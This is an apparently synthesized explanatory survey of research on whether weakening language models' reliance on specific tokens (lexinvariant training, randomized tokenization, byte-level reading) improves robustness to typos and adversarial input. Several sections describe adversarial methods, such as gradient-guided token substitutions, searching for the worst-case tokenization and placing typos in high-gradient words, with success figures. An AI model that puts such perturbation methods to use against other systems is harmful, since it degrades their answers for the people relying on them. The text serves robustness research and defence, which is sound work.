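# Does reducing a language model's reliance on particular words and tokens make it robust to noisy and adversarial input?

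## What does it mean for a model to rely on particular words or tokens?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. A chatbot built on such a model uses these probabilities to produce its answers piece by piece. People write to these systems with misspellings, missing letters and unusual words, and sometimes alter text deliberately to make a model fail. Robustness is the degree to which a model maintains its performance despite such changes. Human readers get past most of them without noticing, but language models handle them less consistently, partly because of the form in which they receive text.

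### From characters to a prediction

Take the phrase "a young swan", and suppose that a model must supply the word it defines. The right answer is "cygnet".

Before a language model reads a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte. The model reads each token as one unit and does not receive its letters separately. Every token comes from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which ranges from 259 entries for a tokenizer that works in single bytes to more than 256,000. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs". If the tokenizer splits it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog". If "dogs" is a single token, that token represents both the animal and the plural.

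Our phrase becomes three tokens: a / young / swan. Each token has a number, and the number picks out a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, the vector by which the model represents the token at its input. The rest of the network computes only with these vectors and ends by giving every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, write the whole arrangement as

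p(x₁, …, xₙ) = T(E(x₁), …, E(xₙ)),

where E is the embedding table and T is everything after it. In an ordinary model E is stable, so "young" has the same vector in every text. The number that stands for "young" carries no trace of its five letters, and whatever a model knows about spelling it has to pick up from its training data.

### One text, many tokenizations

Most current models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding, described in *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The builder of the tokenizer splits a large body of text into bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units and adds the result to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary is full. To process a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. The procedure has no random element, so a given text always yields the same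 sequence of tokens, called its canonical tokenization.

The small pieces stay in the vocabulary after merging, however, so they can be combined to form the same text in other ways. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of "revolution", which may be a single token in canonical form but can also be split into re / v / ol / ution or ten separate letters. Any sequence other than the canonical one that joins to form the same text is a non-canonical tokenization. If a vocabulary contained every fragment of "revolution", the word would have 2⁹ = 512 tokenizations, because each of the nine gaps between letters could be cut or not, and the count multiplies with every further word. Standard training uses only the canonical tokenization of each text.

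### Four changes to the same phrase

| Change | Result | Text | Tokens | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | a youneg swan, read as a / you / neg / swan | changes | change | a reader can recover it |
| Synonym | a youthful swan | changes | change | nearly the same |
| Non-canonical tokenization | a / y / oung / swan | same | change | same |
| Consistent renaming of letters | e kuirp tmer | changes | change | lost, unless there is enough text to break the code |

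The typo and the odd split come from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), which deliberately pairs them. The typo both misspells the word and turns one token into two. The split version also has four tokens but no misspelling, so comparing the two versions separates the effect of the misspelling from the effect of the extra token.

The "Meaning" column is the least clear-cut, because a typo can produce another real word and few synonyms are exact. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed "best" to become "better" and "films" to become "movies" in a film review. "Better" changes what the reviewer wrote, but the review is still favourable, and the model only had to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026)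 said that a change preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. They had a language model judge samples of their altered questions, with human experts also labelling the riskiest kinds, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. So "same meaning" in this field usually means "same right answer on this task", which is a weaker claim.

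Even the term "text" needs some care, because two strings can look identical to a reader but have different bytes and tokens. For example, one of the changes that Altıntaş and colleagues test replaces a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

Of the four changes, only non-canonical tokenization leaves every byte of the text unchanged. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, value it as a probe because a difference in the model's output cannot come from wording, spelling or meaning. The drawback is that someone typing into a chatbot will rarely produce one, because the tokenizer returns the canonical sequence every time.

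Lexical reliance is the degree to which a model's output depends on which exact words or tokens appear, beyond what the meaning requires. The definition excludes the dependence that lets a model tell "swan" from "swam", since a model without it would be useless. It includes cases where "cygnet" becomes less likely only because "young" was split into "y" and "oung". This reliance comes in degrees. Jain and colleagues followed the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-7B through its training and compared its internal vectors for canonical and non-canonical tokenizations of the same prompts. In most layers the two sets of vectors grew closer during training but never coincided, and in the final layer they moved apart. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that tolerance of non-canonical splits also varies a good deal with the language,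 the model and the task.

### Noise and adversarial input

Noise means changes to the input that were not intended to mislead the model. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) lists the usual sources: scanning software that misreads "rn" as "m", speech recognition that writes down a similar-sounding word, and users who mistype. Adversarial input is input that somebody changed to make the model fail, generally by trying many changes and keeping one that works. The same misspelling can be either, depending on how it got there.

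Token substitutions chosen by an attack method can disturb a model's output far more than random substitutions at the same positions. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), the chosen substitutions disturbed the output more in all six models, whether they replaced 5% or 30% of the tokens.

Attackers can try many versions of an input, which explains much of the gap between a model's accuracy under random noise and its accuracy under attack. Suppose a model answers correctly on 99% of the altered versions of a question. Random noise will then cause an error only 1% of the time, but an attacker who can try a thousand versions needs only one failure. If failures were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Real failures are not independent, so the true figure will be lower, but real attackers also have far more than a thousand versions to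 try. When Jia and colleagues allowed each word in a film review to be replaced by one of a few similar words, the median review had 10³¹ possible versions. An ordinarily trained model of that period kept 8% accuracy against an attack that searched among them, compared with 41% on a second task where the attacker could alter only one sentence.

Steger and colleagues tested one small model, Llama-1b, under all three conditions after fine-tuning it in the usual way on puzzles about the letters inside words. It answered 94.0% of the questions correctly with canonical tokenization. Accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points with random tokenizations, and was 6.1% when a search program picked the tokenization that most favoured a wrong answer. The characters in the questions were the same in all three conditions. Puzzles about letters are probably a harsh test of a model's tolerance for unusual tokenizations.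 On twenty more general benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues found that three larger models kept between 73.1% and 93.4% of their original performance with random tokenizations. Those figures are averages over random draws, so performance with the worst tokenization could be much lower.

### Measuring robustness

Three quantities recur in this literature, and Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, define the first two precisely. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged inputs that the model gets right. For robust accuracy, one first fixes a set of permitted changes to each input, for instance at most one typo per word. The model then scores a point on an input only if it is right on every version in the set. Relative drop, the measure in *TokSuite*, is the loss of accuracy as a fraction of where the model began:

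relative drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy on changed input) / clean accuracy.

Imagine a test of 100 questions, each with five misspelled versions. A model gets 50 questions right in every version, the original included. On another 30 it gets the original right but fails on exactly one of the five misspellings. It gets the last 20 wrong throughout. Then:

- Clean accuracy is 80%.
- With one misspelling picked at random per question, expected accuracy is 50 + 30 × 4/5 = 74%. The relative drop is 6/80, or 7.5%.
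- Robust accuracy is 50%, because the 30 questions with a single bad version now count as failures. Measured against this figure, the relative drop is 30/80, or 37.5%.

Both comparisons use the same model and the same misspellings, yet readers could disagree about whether the model is robust.

Researchers can check every version of a question when there are five, but not when there are 10³¹, so they rely on upper and lower bounds for robust accuracy. An attack that searches for versions the model gets wrong will miss some. If it found the bad misspelling for only 20 of the 30 vulnerable questions, the reported accuracy would be 60% instead of the true 50%. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound, which may be well above the true figure, and a stronger attack may lower it. A lower bound comes from mathematical proofs that no permitted change alters the answer to a given question.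 These proofs tend to miss some safe questions. If they covered only 40 of the 50 safe questions, the certified accuracy would be 40%. Many impressive defence results in this field are upper bounds, so it is worth checking which kind of bound a reported number is.

Relative drop can also be misleading. A model that falls from 40% to 38% has a smaller relative drop than one that falls from 80% to 74%, but it is still much less accurate. Models near chance level have little accuracy to lose, so *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) sets aside 13 of its 41 models. High clean accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. In the same study, the model with the best clean score lost nearly nine times as much to typos as the most robust model, though this comes from a single random draw of typos.

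Each figure for robust accuracy also applies only to the set of changes used to measure it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that withstands token substitutions may still fail on paraphrases or character-level changes, and that a defence against one kind of attack sometimes makes another kind more effective.

### The hypothesis

The idea that loosening a model's tie to its tokens might help has a fairly exact source. Huang and colleagues studied an extreme case, a model with no stable embeddings at all. They call a model lexinvariant if it gives a sequence the same probability after any consistent renaming of its tokens:

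p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) for every one-to-one renaming π.

If the tokens are letters, a lexinvariant model must assign "a big banana" exactly the same probability as "e cop cekeke". If the tokens are words, it must assign "a young swan" the same probability as any other sequence of three different words. Huang and colleagues stress that this property is far too strong for practical use, and they also tried a partial version in which only some tokens lose their stable embeddings. They suggest that regularization towards lexinvariance "could improve" models' robustness "by making them less sensitive to adversarial attacks or noise", and could also improve reasoning and generalization across languages and domains. They ran no experiment on noise or attacks and left the question to future work.

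Invariance to renaming does not imply robustness to typos. The conjecture is still plausible, since a model that relies less on the identity of "young" should be hurt less by losing it. But a consistent renaming replaces a token everywhere, which preserves the pattern of repetitions, the only information a fully lexinvariant model can use. A typo changes one occurrence, leaves the others alone and often changes the number of tokens, so it can disrupt that pattern. Lexinvariance could conceivably even make typos more harmful. Only experiments can settle the question, and since few exist for lexinvariance itself, much of the relevant evidence comes from other methods that reduce reliance on particular tokens.

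There are four main ways to weaken it:

- **Unstable embeddings** give some or all tokens a fresh random vector in each training text, so that the model must work out their roles from context.
- **Subword regularization** trains the model on randomly varied tokenizations of the same text.
- **Byte-level models** read bytes instead of tokens from a learned vocabulary, so that a typo alters a byte or two and leaves the neighbouring units as they were.
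- **Merging or hiding words** gives similar words one shared code, or masks some words altogether, so that their exact form never reaches the model.

Adversarial training and input preprocessing are alternative defences that do not aim to reduce a model's reliance on particular words or tokens. Adversarial training exposes the model to inputs or embeddings that the trainer has changed to raise the model's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Input preprocessing leaves the model unchanged and corrects, normalizes, rewrites or filters the text before it reaches the model.

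## Why can one wrong character disturb a model more than a missing word?

A typo can disturb a model more than a missing word, even though it removes almost no information from the sentence. In "she ate an applle on the train", every letter of "apple" is still there, along with an extra one. If the word is missing, the reader has to guess what she ate.

The tokenizer can turn one wrong character into a larger change to the model's input than a missing word. A common word such as "apple" usually has its own token, and *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) counts eleven entries for it in GPT-4's vocabulary, which differ in details such as capital letters. Deleting the word removes one token and leaves the others unchanged. "Applle" has no entry, so the tokenizer replaces that one token with several smaller pieces, such as app / l / le (an illustrative split), none of which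 has much to do with the word's meaning. Most typos split a word into several tokens because misspelled words rarely have an entry in the vocabulary, as Kaplan, Oren and colleagues note in *From Tokens to Words* (2024).

Token-edit distance measures the disturbance as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the old sequence into the new one. Deleting "apple" gives a distance of 1, while misspelling it as above gives 3, from one replacement and two insertions.

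### What noise did to 27 models

Tao and colleagues measured the effect on nine sentence-embedding models and on 18 language models that generate text and have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. A sentence-embedding model turns a whole sentence into one vector, placing sentences with similar meanings close together. The researchers tested four types of noise. Character noise replaces each character with a random one with probability ε, and word dropout removes each word with probability ε. The other two types imitate hitting a neighbouring key and errors made by scanning software. The rate ε ranged from 0 to 0.5.

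The sentence-embedding models had to judge how similar two sentences were, and their score was the agreement with human ratings. For the language models, the score reflected how little the noise moved the probabilities of the next token. Tao and colleagues fitted both declines with the same formula:

ρ(ε) / ρ(0) = A e^(−kε) + (1 − A).

Here ρ(ε) is the score at noise rate ε, A is the share of the score that noise can destroy, and k is the speed at which it does so. For the nine sentence-embedding models A came out at about 1, which leaves k to describe the whole decline. It lay between 1.41 and 1.57 under word dropout, and between 5.68 and 8.70 under character noise. With a tenth of the words missing, these models kept 87% to 89% of their clean score. With a tenth of the characters replaced, they kept 51% to 63%. (The fit is loose in the second case, where the formula would predict 42% to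 57%.)

Across five tokenizer families, character noise also produced 4 to 10 times the token-edit distance of word dropout at the same rate. This is partly because character noise damages more words. If each character has a 10% chance of being changed, 41% of five-letter words are damaged (1 − 0.9⁵), while word dropout at the same rate removes 10%. The gap per edit is smaller. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

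Character noise also made the models' scores vary more than word dropout did. Tao and colleagues took each model's score relative to its score on clean text, then divided the standard deviation of these relative scores by their mean. For the sentence-embedding models, the result was 2.2% under word dropout and 14.2% under character noise. For the language models, it was 2.0% and 4.8%. Their explanation is that deleting a word affects every tokenizer about equally, whereas different vocabularies split a misspelling in different ways. Within two groups of sentence-embedding models that each shared a tokenizer, the variation under character noise was smaller, at 5.6% and 8.6%.

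Models that share a tokenizer often share an architecture too, so that comparison can't separate the two causes. A better experiment kept the nine models fixed and varied the noise. Tao and colleagues corrupted the same share of characters each time, but grouped the errors into longer runs so that they affected fewer words. As the runs grew from one character to twelve, token-edit distance halved and the spread between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

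The close agreement under word dropout comes instead from training. Eight encoders (models that process text but don't generate it) had been pretrained on quite different tasks, and their spread under word dropout was initially 14.3%. All eight were then briefly trained in the same way to place related sentences near each other, which reduced the spread to 2.8%. The same training only reduced the spread under character noise from 29.7% to 13.0%. A finding about missing words may therefore carry over from one sentence-embedding model to another, but a finding about typos needs to be checked on each tokenizer.

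### How much of the damage comes from the tokenizer?

If a wrong character disturbs a model by changing how a word splits into tokens, a model that reads single characters should avoid the problem, because one changed character changes only one of its tokens. Tao and colleagues trained such a model, CANINE, and three ordinary encoders in the same way. When a tenth of the characters were replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the others kept 49% to 55%. All four handled missing words about equally well.

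The ordinary encoders lost 47% of their score on average, while CANINE, which reads characters directly instead of using a tokenizer, lost 30%. On those figures, the tokenizer accounts for roughly a third of the damage. This comparison is the nearest thing to a causal test in the study, but CANINE is a single model that also differs from the others in architecture and pretraining, so the true share could be higher or lower.

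Tao and colleagues similarly call token-edit distance a strong mediator of the damage, but not the whole cause. When a word edit and a character edit change the same number of tokens, the word edit moves the model's representation about three times as far. One wrong character changes two or three times as many tokens as one missing word, but each changed token does about a third of the harm. If harm grows in proportion to the number of tokens changed, the two edits do about the same harm on average. Which is worse in a given sentence would then depend on the words, and misspelling "apple" probably does more harm than deleting "the".

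The number of extra tokens does not explain the disturbance either. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lengthened school maths problems by inserting fillers such as "um" and "you know", leaving the original words intact. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, solved 84.0% of these problems, compared with 84.5% of the clean ones. It solved 70.6% when a tenth of the words had a wrong letter from a neighbouring key, and 56.9% when a tenth had two adjacent letters swapped.

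Results from the larger Llama-3.3-70B count against the idea that harm depends only on how much an error breaks up the tokenization. The model solved 95% of clean problems and 79% of those with swapped letters. Simulated scanning errors broke up the tokenization more than the swaps did, but the model still solved 91%, and 93% when the errors affected twice as many words. These figures are rough because each condition had 100 problems. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors leave fragments that are familiar from training.

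### How sensitive are models now?

Moradi and Samwald reported in 2021 that language models of the time, such as Google's BERT, lost accuracy when their input contained small errors. Today's models are far more capable but still lose some accuracy on such input.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the widest recent survey. It tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, in up to 12 languages. Its typo generator imitates human typing mistakes. It hits neighbouring keys, changes longer words more often, leaves the first letter alone, and swaps two letters only if different hands would type them. It also leaves digits and number words unchanged, so that maths problems keep their meaning. It makes 10, 40 or 70 typos per 100 words.

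The scores below are for one mid-sized model, Gemma-3-4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi.

| Task | 10 typos per 100 words | 40 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| School maths | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |
| Translation | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |

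Across all the models, Zhao and colleagues found the first task the most robust and maths the most fragile. At the lightest noise level, the Qwen models' scores on the first task barely moved. The task looks less robust at the heavy noise levels in the table. Guessing among its three possible answers would score about 33, and by the last column the model has lost more than half of its margin over guessing.

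Scores depend heavily on the kind of typo. At 70 typos per 100 words, the same model scored 38.8 on maths with the imitated human typos, but only 12.0 when the generator ignored the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues think that models handle realistic typos better because their training data contained similar ones. The gap is a reason for caution about experiments that insert random characters, including the harshest of Tao and colleagues' conditions.

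Larger models were generally more robust. At the lightest noise level, the relative drop across all tasks fell from 9.9% in the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% in the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% in OLMo. Qwen showed no such trend, with drops of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, had already concluded that scale reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Tao and colleagues' measurements, however, character noise changed the next-token probabilities most in the two largest models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Perhaps a large model's probabilities can shift a good deal before its answer changes.

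In Zhao and colleagues' survey, neither instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) nor more worked examples in the prompt made the models more robust. Robustness clearly differed by language. Qwen's relative drop was 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Gemma's score fell 11.9% in Russian but rose slightly in English.

There is less evidence for commercial models. Zhu and colleagues added errors to a tenth of the words, one per word, and averaged the results over four benchmarks: two on common sense, one on reading and one on school maths.

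| Model | Clean accuracy | Wrong neighbouring key | Two letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, lost about as much accuracy to wrong keys as GPT-4o, which is two years older. It lost more when it reasoned before answering. Zhu and colleagues suspect that an early misreading spreads through the longer chain of steps. The size of this extra loss is uncertain because the commercial models answered only 100 questions per benchmark, which puts a margin of about four percentage points around each average.

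*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports a smaller loss for another reasoning model. When typos were added at a rate of 5% to the questions of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, GPT-5-thinking-nano's score fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. The score of GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before answering, fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. The reasoning model's score fell even though most of its written steps suggested that it had detected the typo, so noticing an error evidently isn't enough to undo its effect.

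### Why most misspellings do little harm

GPT-5.4 still answers at least three in four questions correctly when a tenth of the words are misspelled, even though a typo can split a word into several tokens. This is partly because language models join split words back together. They need to do this even when the spelling is perfect, because the tokenizer routinely splits rare words.

Kaplan and colleagues traced the process in Llama-2-7B, a model with 32 layers, each of which revises the vector at every token. They took words that normally have a single token, split them at random into two to five pieces, and gave them to the model after 100 tokens of the original text. At each layer, they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the embedding of the whole word than to any other embedding. By layer 15, this was true for more than 80% of the words. Then they replaced the artificial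 splits with typos that swapped two letters, dropped one or added one. The success rate fell to about 40%. If a word counts as recovered when it meets this test at any layer, the figures are 93% for splits and 66% for typos. The model therefore recovered words less often from typos than from unfamiliar splits of correctly spelled words.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located more exactly where models join word pieces. They paired splits that share a piece, such as po / or, which Llama-2-7B rebuilds well as "poor", and err / or, which it rebuilds badly as "error". They then copied the output of one component at a time from the first run into the second, to see which components made "poor" appear there. In all twelve models they examined, the joining happened in two stages, within about the first third of the layers. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information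 between positions, carries a signal from the first piece to the last. The feed-forward part then combines this signal with the last piece, producing something close to the vector of the whole word.

Where a word is split can determine whether the model still recognizes it. Llama-2-7B makes nearly the same predictions after ad / vanced as after the usual single token "advanced". After advance / d, it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as though the stray "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". A typo can leave the same kind of stray piece, but Busigin and Pinter tested only splits of correctly spelled words, so applying their result to typos is an inference.

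Later layers can use the rest of the sentence to recover a misspelled word. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* identifies neurons that respond more strongly to typos than to clean text or to correctly spelled words split into different tokens. In the Gemma 2 models, more of these neurons were active in the early middle layers, which use the wider context, when the model recovered from a typo. Switching these neurons off in the smallest Gemma 2 model cut accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73% and on clean definitions from 100% to 84%. This suggests that models handle typos largely with the mechanisms they use for ordinary text.

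Context is so useful because most English words can still be told apart when their inner letters are scrambled. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, sorted the inner letters of every word in a large British corpus, which makes "form" and "from" identical. Of about 1.1 million distinct words, only 1,372 became indistinguishable from another word. When the rest of the sentence was free of errors, BERT picked the right word 97% of the time in these ambiguous cases.

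Numbers don't have this protection. If a problem says "61 apples" instead of "16", the rest of the problem may not reveal the mistake. Zhu and colleagues tested four open models on maths problems they had solved in clean form. Swapped letters or digits made the answer wrong in 77% of cases when they changed a numeral, and in 33% of cases otherwise. Changing a numeral changes the question, so some of the maths losses in their study are weak evidence of reliance on particular words. This probably helps explain why the maths losses are so much larger than the losses Zhao and colleagues found at the same noise level.

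Zhu and colleagues also tested the model on problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Misspelling the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, while misspelling an equally long stretch of the irrelevant part lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The misspelled words drew the model's attention in both cases, but only the relevant part held information needed to solve the problem.

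Attention to the fragments also helps a model repair the broken word. When Zhu and colleagues gave four models the attention pattern from the clean text but left the broken words in place, three of them did significantly worse. Restoring both the attention pattern and the original embeddings recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. This fits the account of how models join the pieces of a word, since a model that doesn't attend to the fragments can't combine them.

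### Random and chosen substitutions

An attacker can choose both where to put an error and which replacement to use. *How Perturbations Propagate* isolates the effect of choosing the replacement, because the positions were random in both conditions. For the chosen substitutions, a program used the model's gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would raise the loss. It used these estimates to pick 50 candidates, then tried them and kept the most harmful.

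With up to 5% of the tokens replaced, GPT-2's continuation differed from the original by 18% after random substitutions and by 25% after ones chosen using gradients, measured by edit distance. At 30%, the figures were 57% and 64%. Most of the advantage of the chosen substitutions came from trying many candidates. At the 30% rate, random substitutions gave an average loss of 8.52. Using only the gradient's first suggestion gave 8.91, which is little worse for the model, while trying 50 candidates gave 11.03 and trying 100 gave 11.65.

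The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and neither kind of substitution preserves meaning. The experiment therefore shows how much the choice of tokens can add to the damage, but not how much of that damage comes from reliance on particular words.

Which word contains the typo can matter even more. In an early experiment on judging whether sentences from film reviews were favourable, *Adv-BERT* (2020) reports that one typo in the word with the largest gradient cut BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%. Accuracy fell only to 86.1% with a typo in a random word, and to 91.7% with one in the word with the smallest gradient. Targeting words by gradient is most useful when the text must still look nearly normal, which allows only a few typos. From seven typos on, random placement did more damage, and with ten, accuracy was 39.3% for random words and 53.0% for targeted ones.

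## Does training with unstable token embeddings make a model robust?

The misspelling "applle" does harm partly because it breaks the word into pieces, so the input no longer contains the learned vector for "apple". A model that never learned such a vector could not be harmed in this way. Huang and colleagues trained models of this kind and conjectured that such training would improve robustness, but they did not measure it, and no one seems to have tested it since. The support for their conjecture therefore comes from how these models work and from results on logic and computer code, where renaming is common.

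### Reading every text as if it were in code

A lexinvariant model gives a text the same probability after any consistent renaming of its tokens, so it has to infer what each token means from context, as if deciphering a coded message.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a language that has two letters and only two texts, babbbb and ababab, which are equally common. An ordinary model that has learned the language can identify the text from its first letter, since only ababab begins with a. A lexinvariant model can't, because a and b may have been swapped. Swapping them turns babbbb into abaaaa, so after the letters aba, the text could be ababab unchanged, with b next, or babbbb swapped, with a next. The model gives each letter a probability of 1/2. If the fourth letter is b, only ababab fits, and from then on the model predicts as well as the ordinary model did after one letter.

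The same calculation works for any language:

p′(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_π P(π | x₁, …, xₙ) · p(π⁻¹(xₙ₊₁) | π⁻¹(x₁), …, π⁻¹(xₙ)).

The lexinvariant prediction p′ is a weighted sum of the ordinary model's predictions p on the text decoded with each possible key π. Each prediction's weight is the probability of its key given the text so far.

Huang and colleagues proved that p′ approaches p if the text is long enough. Let d be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T the length of the text. At each position, add up the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for the next token. The average of these sums over the text is at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ, once

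T ≥ (d / ε⁴) · polylog(d, 1/ε, 1/δ),

where the last factor grows only as a power of logarithms. The result holds for any language, however irregular. There are d! possible keys, but the length needed depends on the logarithm of that number, which is roughly d log d. The intuition is that each new token either helps to rule out wrong keys or is about equally likely under all the keys that remain, in which case not knowing the key does no harm.

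Under this bound, the amount of text needed also depends heavily on vocabulary size. Ignoring logarithmic factors, going from a vocabulary of 128 characters to one of 32,000 tokens requires 250 times as much text, while halving ε requires 16 times as much.

### Building and testing such a model

To build a lexinvariant model, Huang and colleagues replaced the embedding table with random vectors. For each training text, they drew a new vector for every token from the same normal distribution, so "young" has one vector throughout a text and an unrelated one in the next. The output layer uses the same vectors, so the model predicts a token by producing a vector close to the one that token has in the current text. Renaming the tokens only changes which random vector each one gets, so predictions averaged over many draws can't depend on the names.

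The models had 150 million parameters and read texts of 512 tokens. With single characters as tokens, the lexinvariant model reached a perplexity of 3.38 by the end of a text, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options among which a model is choosing, so a perfect score is 1. Early in the text, the gap had been nine times the ordinary model's average perplexity. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly, because a 512-token text contains only a small part of the vocabulary and repeats few tokens. It closed faster on code than on Wikipedia articles, because code is more regular.

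To test whether the model works out the key, Huang and colleagues gave it English in a substitution cipher, which replaces each character consistently with another. They trained a small additional network to predict the original character from the model's internal vectors. By the last 100 characters of a text, this network recovered the key with an average accuracy of 99.6%. In one example, z replaces every b in a short story about "Joe's zat". The main candidates for z narrow to b, h, c and m, then settle on b near the end, after the word "zackward" appears.

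Lexinvariant models also did well on puzzles with arbitrary symbols. In LookUp, the prompt lists pairs of symbols, and the model must give the partner of one symbol. In Permutation, it must rearrange a string of symbols the way the examples do. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training text | Tokens | LookUp, ordinary | LookUp, lexinvariant | Permutation, ordinary | Permutation, lexinvariant |
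|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (mixed sources) | characters | 48.5 | 91.8 | 27.7 | 59.4 |
| The Pile | 32,000 | 21.5 | 92.1 | 22.8 | 55.6 |
| Wikipedia | characters | 38.3 | 59.7 | 20.8 | 60.5 |
| Wikipedia | 32,000 | 8.8 | 59.4 | 9.9 | 50.9 |
| GitHub code | characters | 42.4 | 86.7 | 21.0 | 71.6 |
| GitHub code | 32,000 | 4.3 | 80.2 | 8.6 | 67.4 |

The advantage depends partly on the choice of symbols. The puzzles in the table draw symbols evenly from the vocabulary, and most of those symbols are rare in real text. When Huang and colleagues drew common symbols more often, the ordinary GitHub model with a 32,000-token vocabulary improved on LookUp from 4.3% to 59.3%. The ordinary character-level Wikipedia model overtook its lexinvariant counterpart, 75.6% to 63.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the ordinary character-level models gained by guessing the most common letters.

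### Making only some tokens unstable

A fully lexinvariant model has no stored word meanings to draw on at the start of a text, so it cannot produce the fact that a young swan is a cygnet unless the text has already supplied it. In their partial version, Huang and colleagues left most tokens stable. They kept an ordinary learned embedding table and altered the training text, replacing each token xᵢ with π(xᵢ) with probability p, where π was a random renaming of the vocabulary. They did this rather than mix random vectors with learned ones because learned vectors are often longer, which lets a model tell the two apart and ignore the random ones.

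Huang and colleagues tested a model with p = 0.2 on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, with three worked examples in each prompt. Compared with an ordinary model of similar size, it was 25% more likely to do better on a task than to do worse, especially on tasks that involve retrieving information. This is modest evidence because it counts tasks without measuring how large the gains were. One of the tasks uses questions with the hesitations and self-corrections of speech, a kind of noise, but they report results only for whole categories of tasks.

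Their description doesn't specify whether they drew the choice separately at each position or once per token, and the difference could matter a good deal for robustness. If they drew it at each position, one "young" in a text might become "carburettor" while the next stayed "young". That amounts to random word substitution, so the model would get direct practice with noise. If they drew it once per token, every "young" in the text would change together, and the model would practice only on renaming. An experiment on robustness would need to try both.

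*Dual Process Learning* (2024) offers another compromise, which makes embeddings unstable during training instead of from text to text. Active forgetting resets the embedding table to random values at intervals throughout training, while temporary forgetting stops the resets after the early part. The paper reports that ordinary training separates noun embeddings from adjective embeddings, so the random vector of a token not seen in training resembles neither. Active forgetting leaves no such separation. After temporary forgetting, common tokens are separated but rare ones stay close to their random starting points, and the model handles unseen tokens while keeping what it has memorized. This could help with new words, but it is less obviously useful for typos, which mostly produce familiar fragments such as "app" and "le" in the wrong place.

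### Why fixed codes are not lexinvariant

A model can also have stable embeddings without learning them. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) numbered 65,536 tokens and wrote each number as 16 binary digits. The model receives these digits, repeated 64 times to fill its input, and training never changes them. Over three training runs, average perplexity was 2.36 with the codes and 2.44 with a learned table, a difference smaller than the spread between runs of the same kind. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), Bochkov found that learned embeddings did better in larger models, with about 1.7 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, the model with a learned table scored 57.8%, and models with four kinds of fixed code scored between 51.4% and 53.3%.

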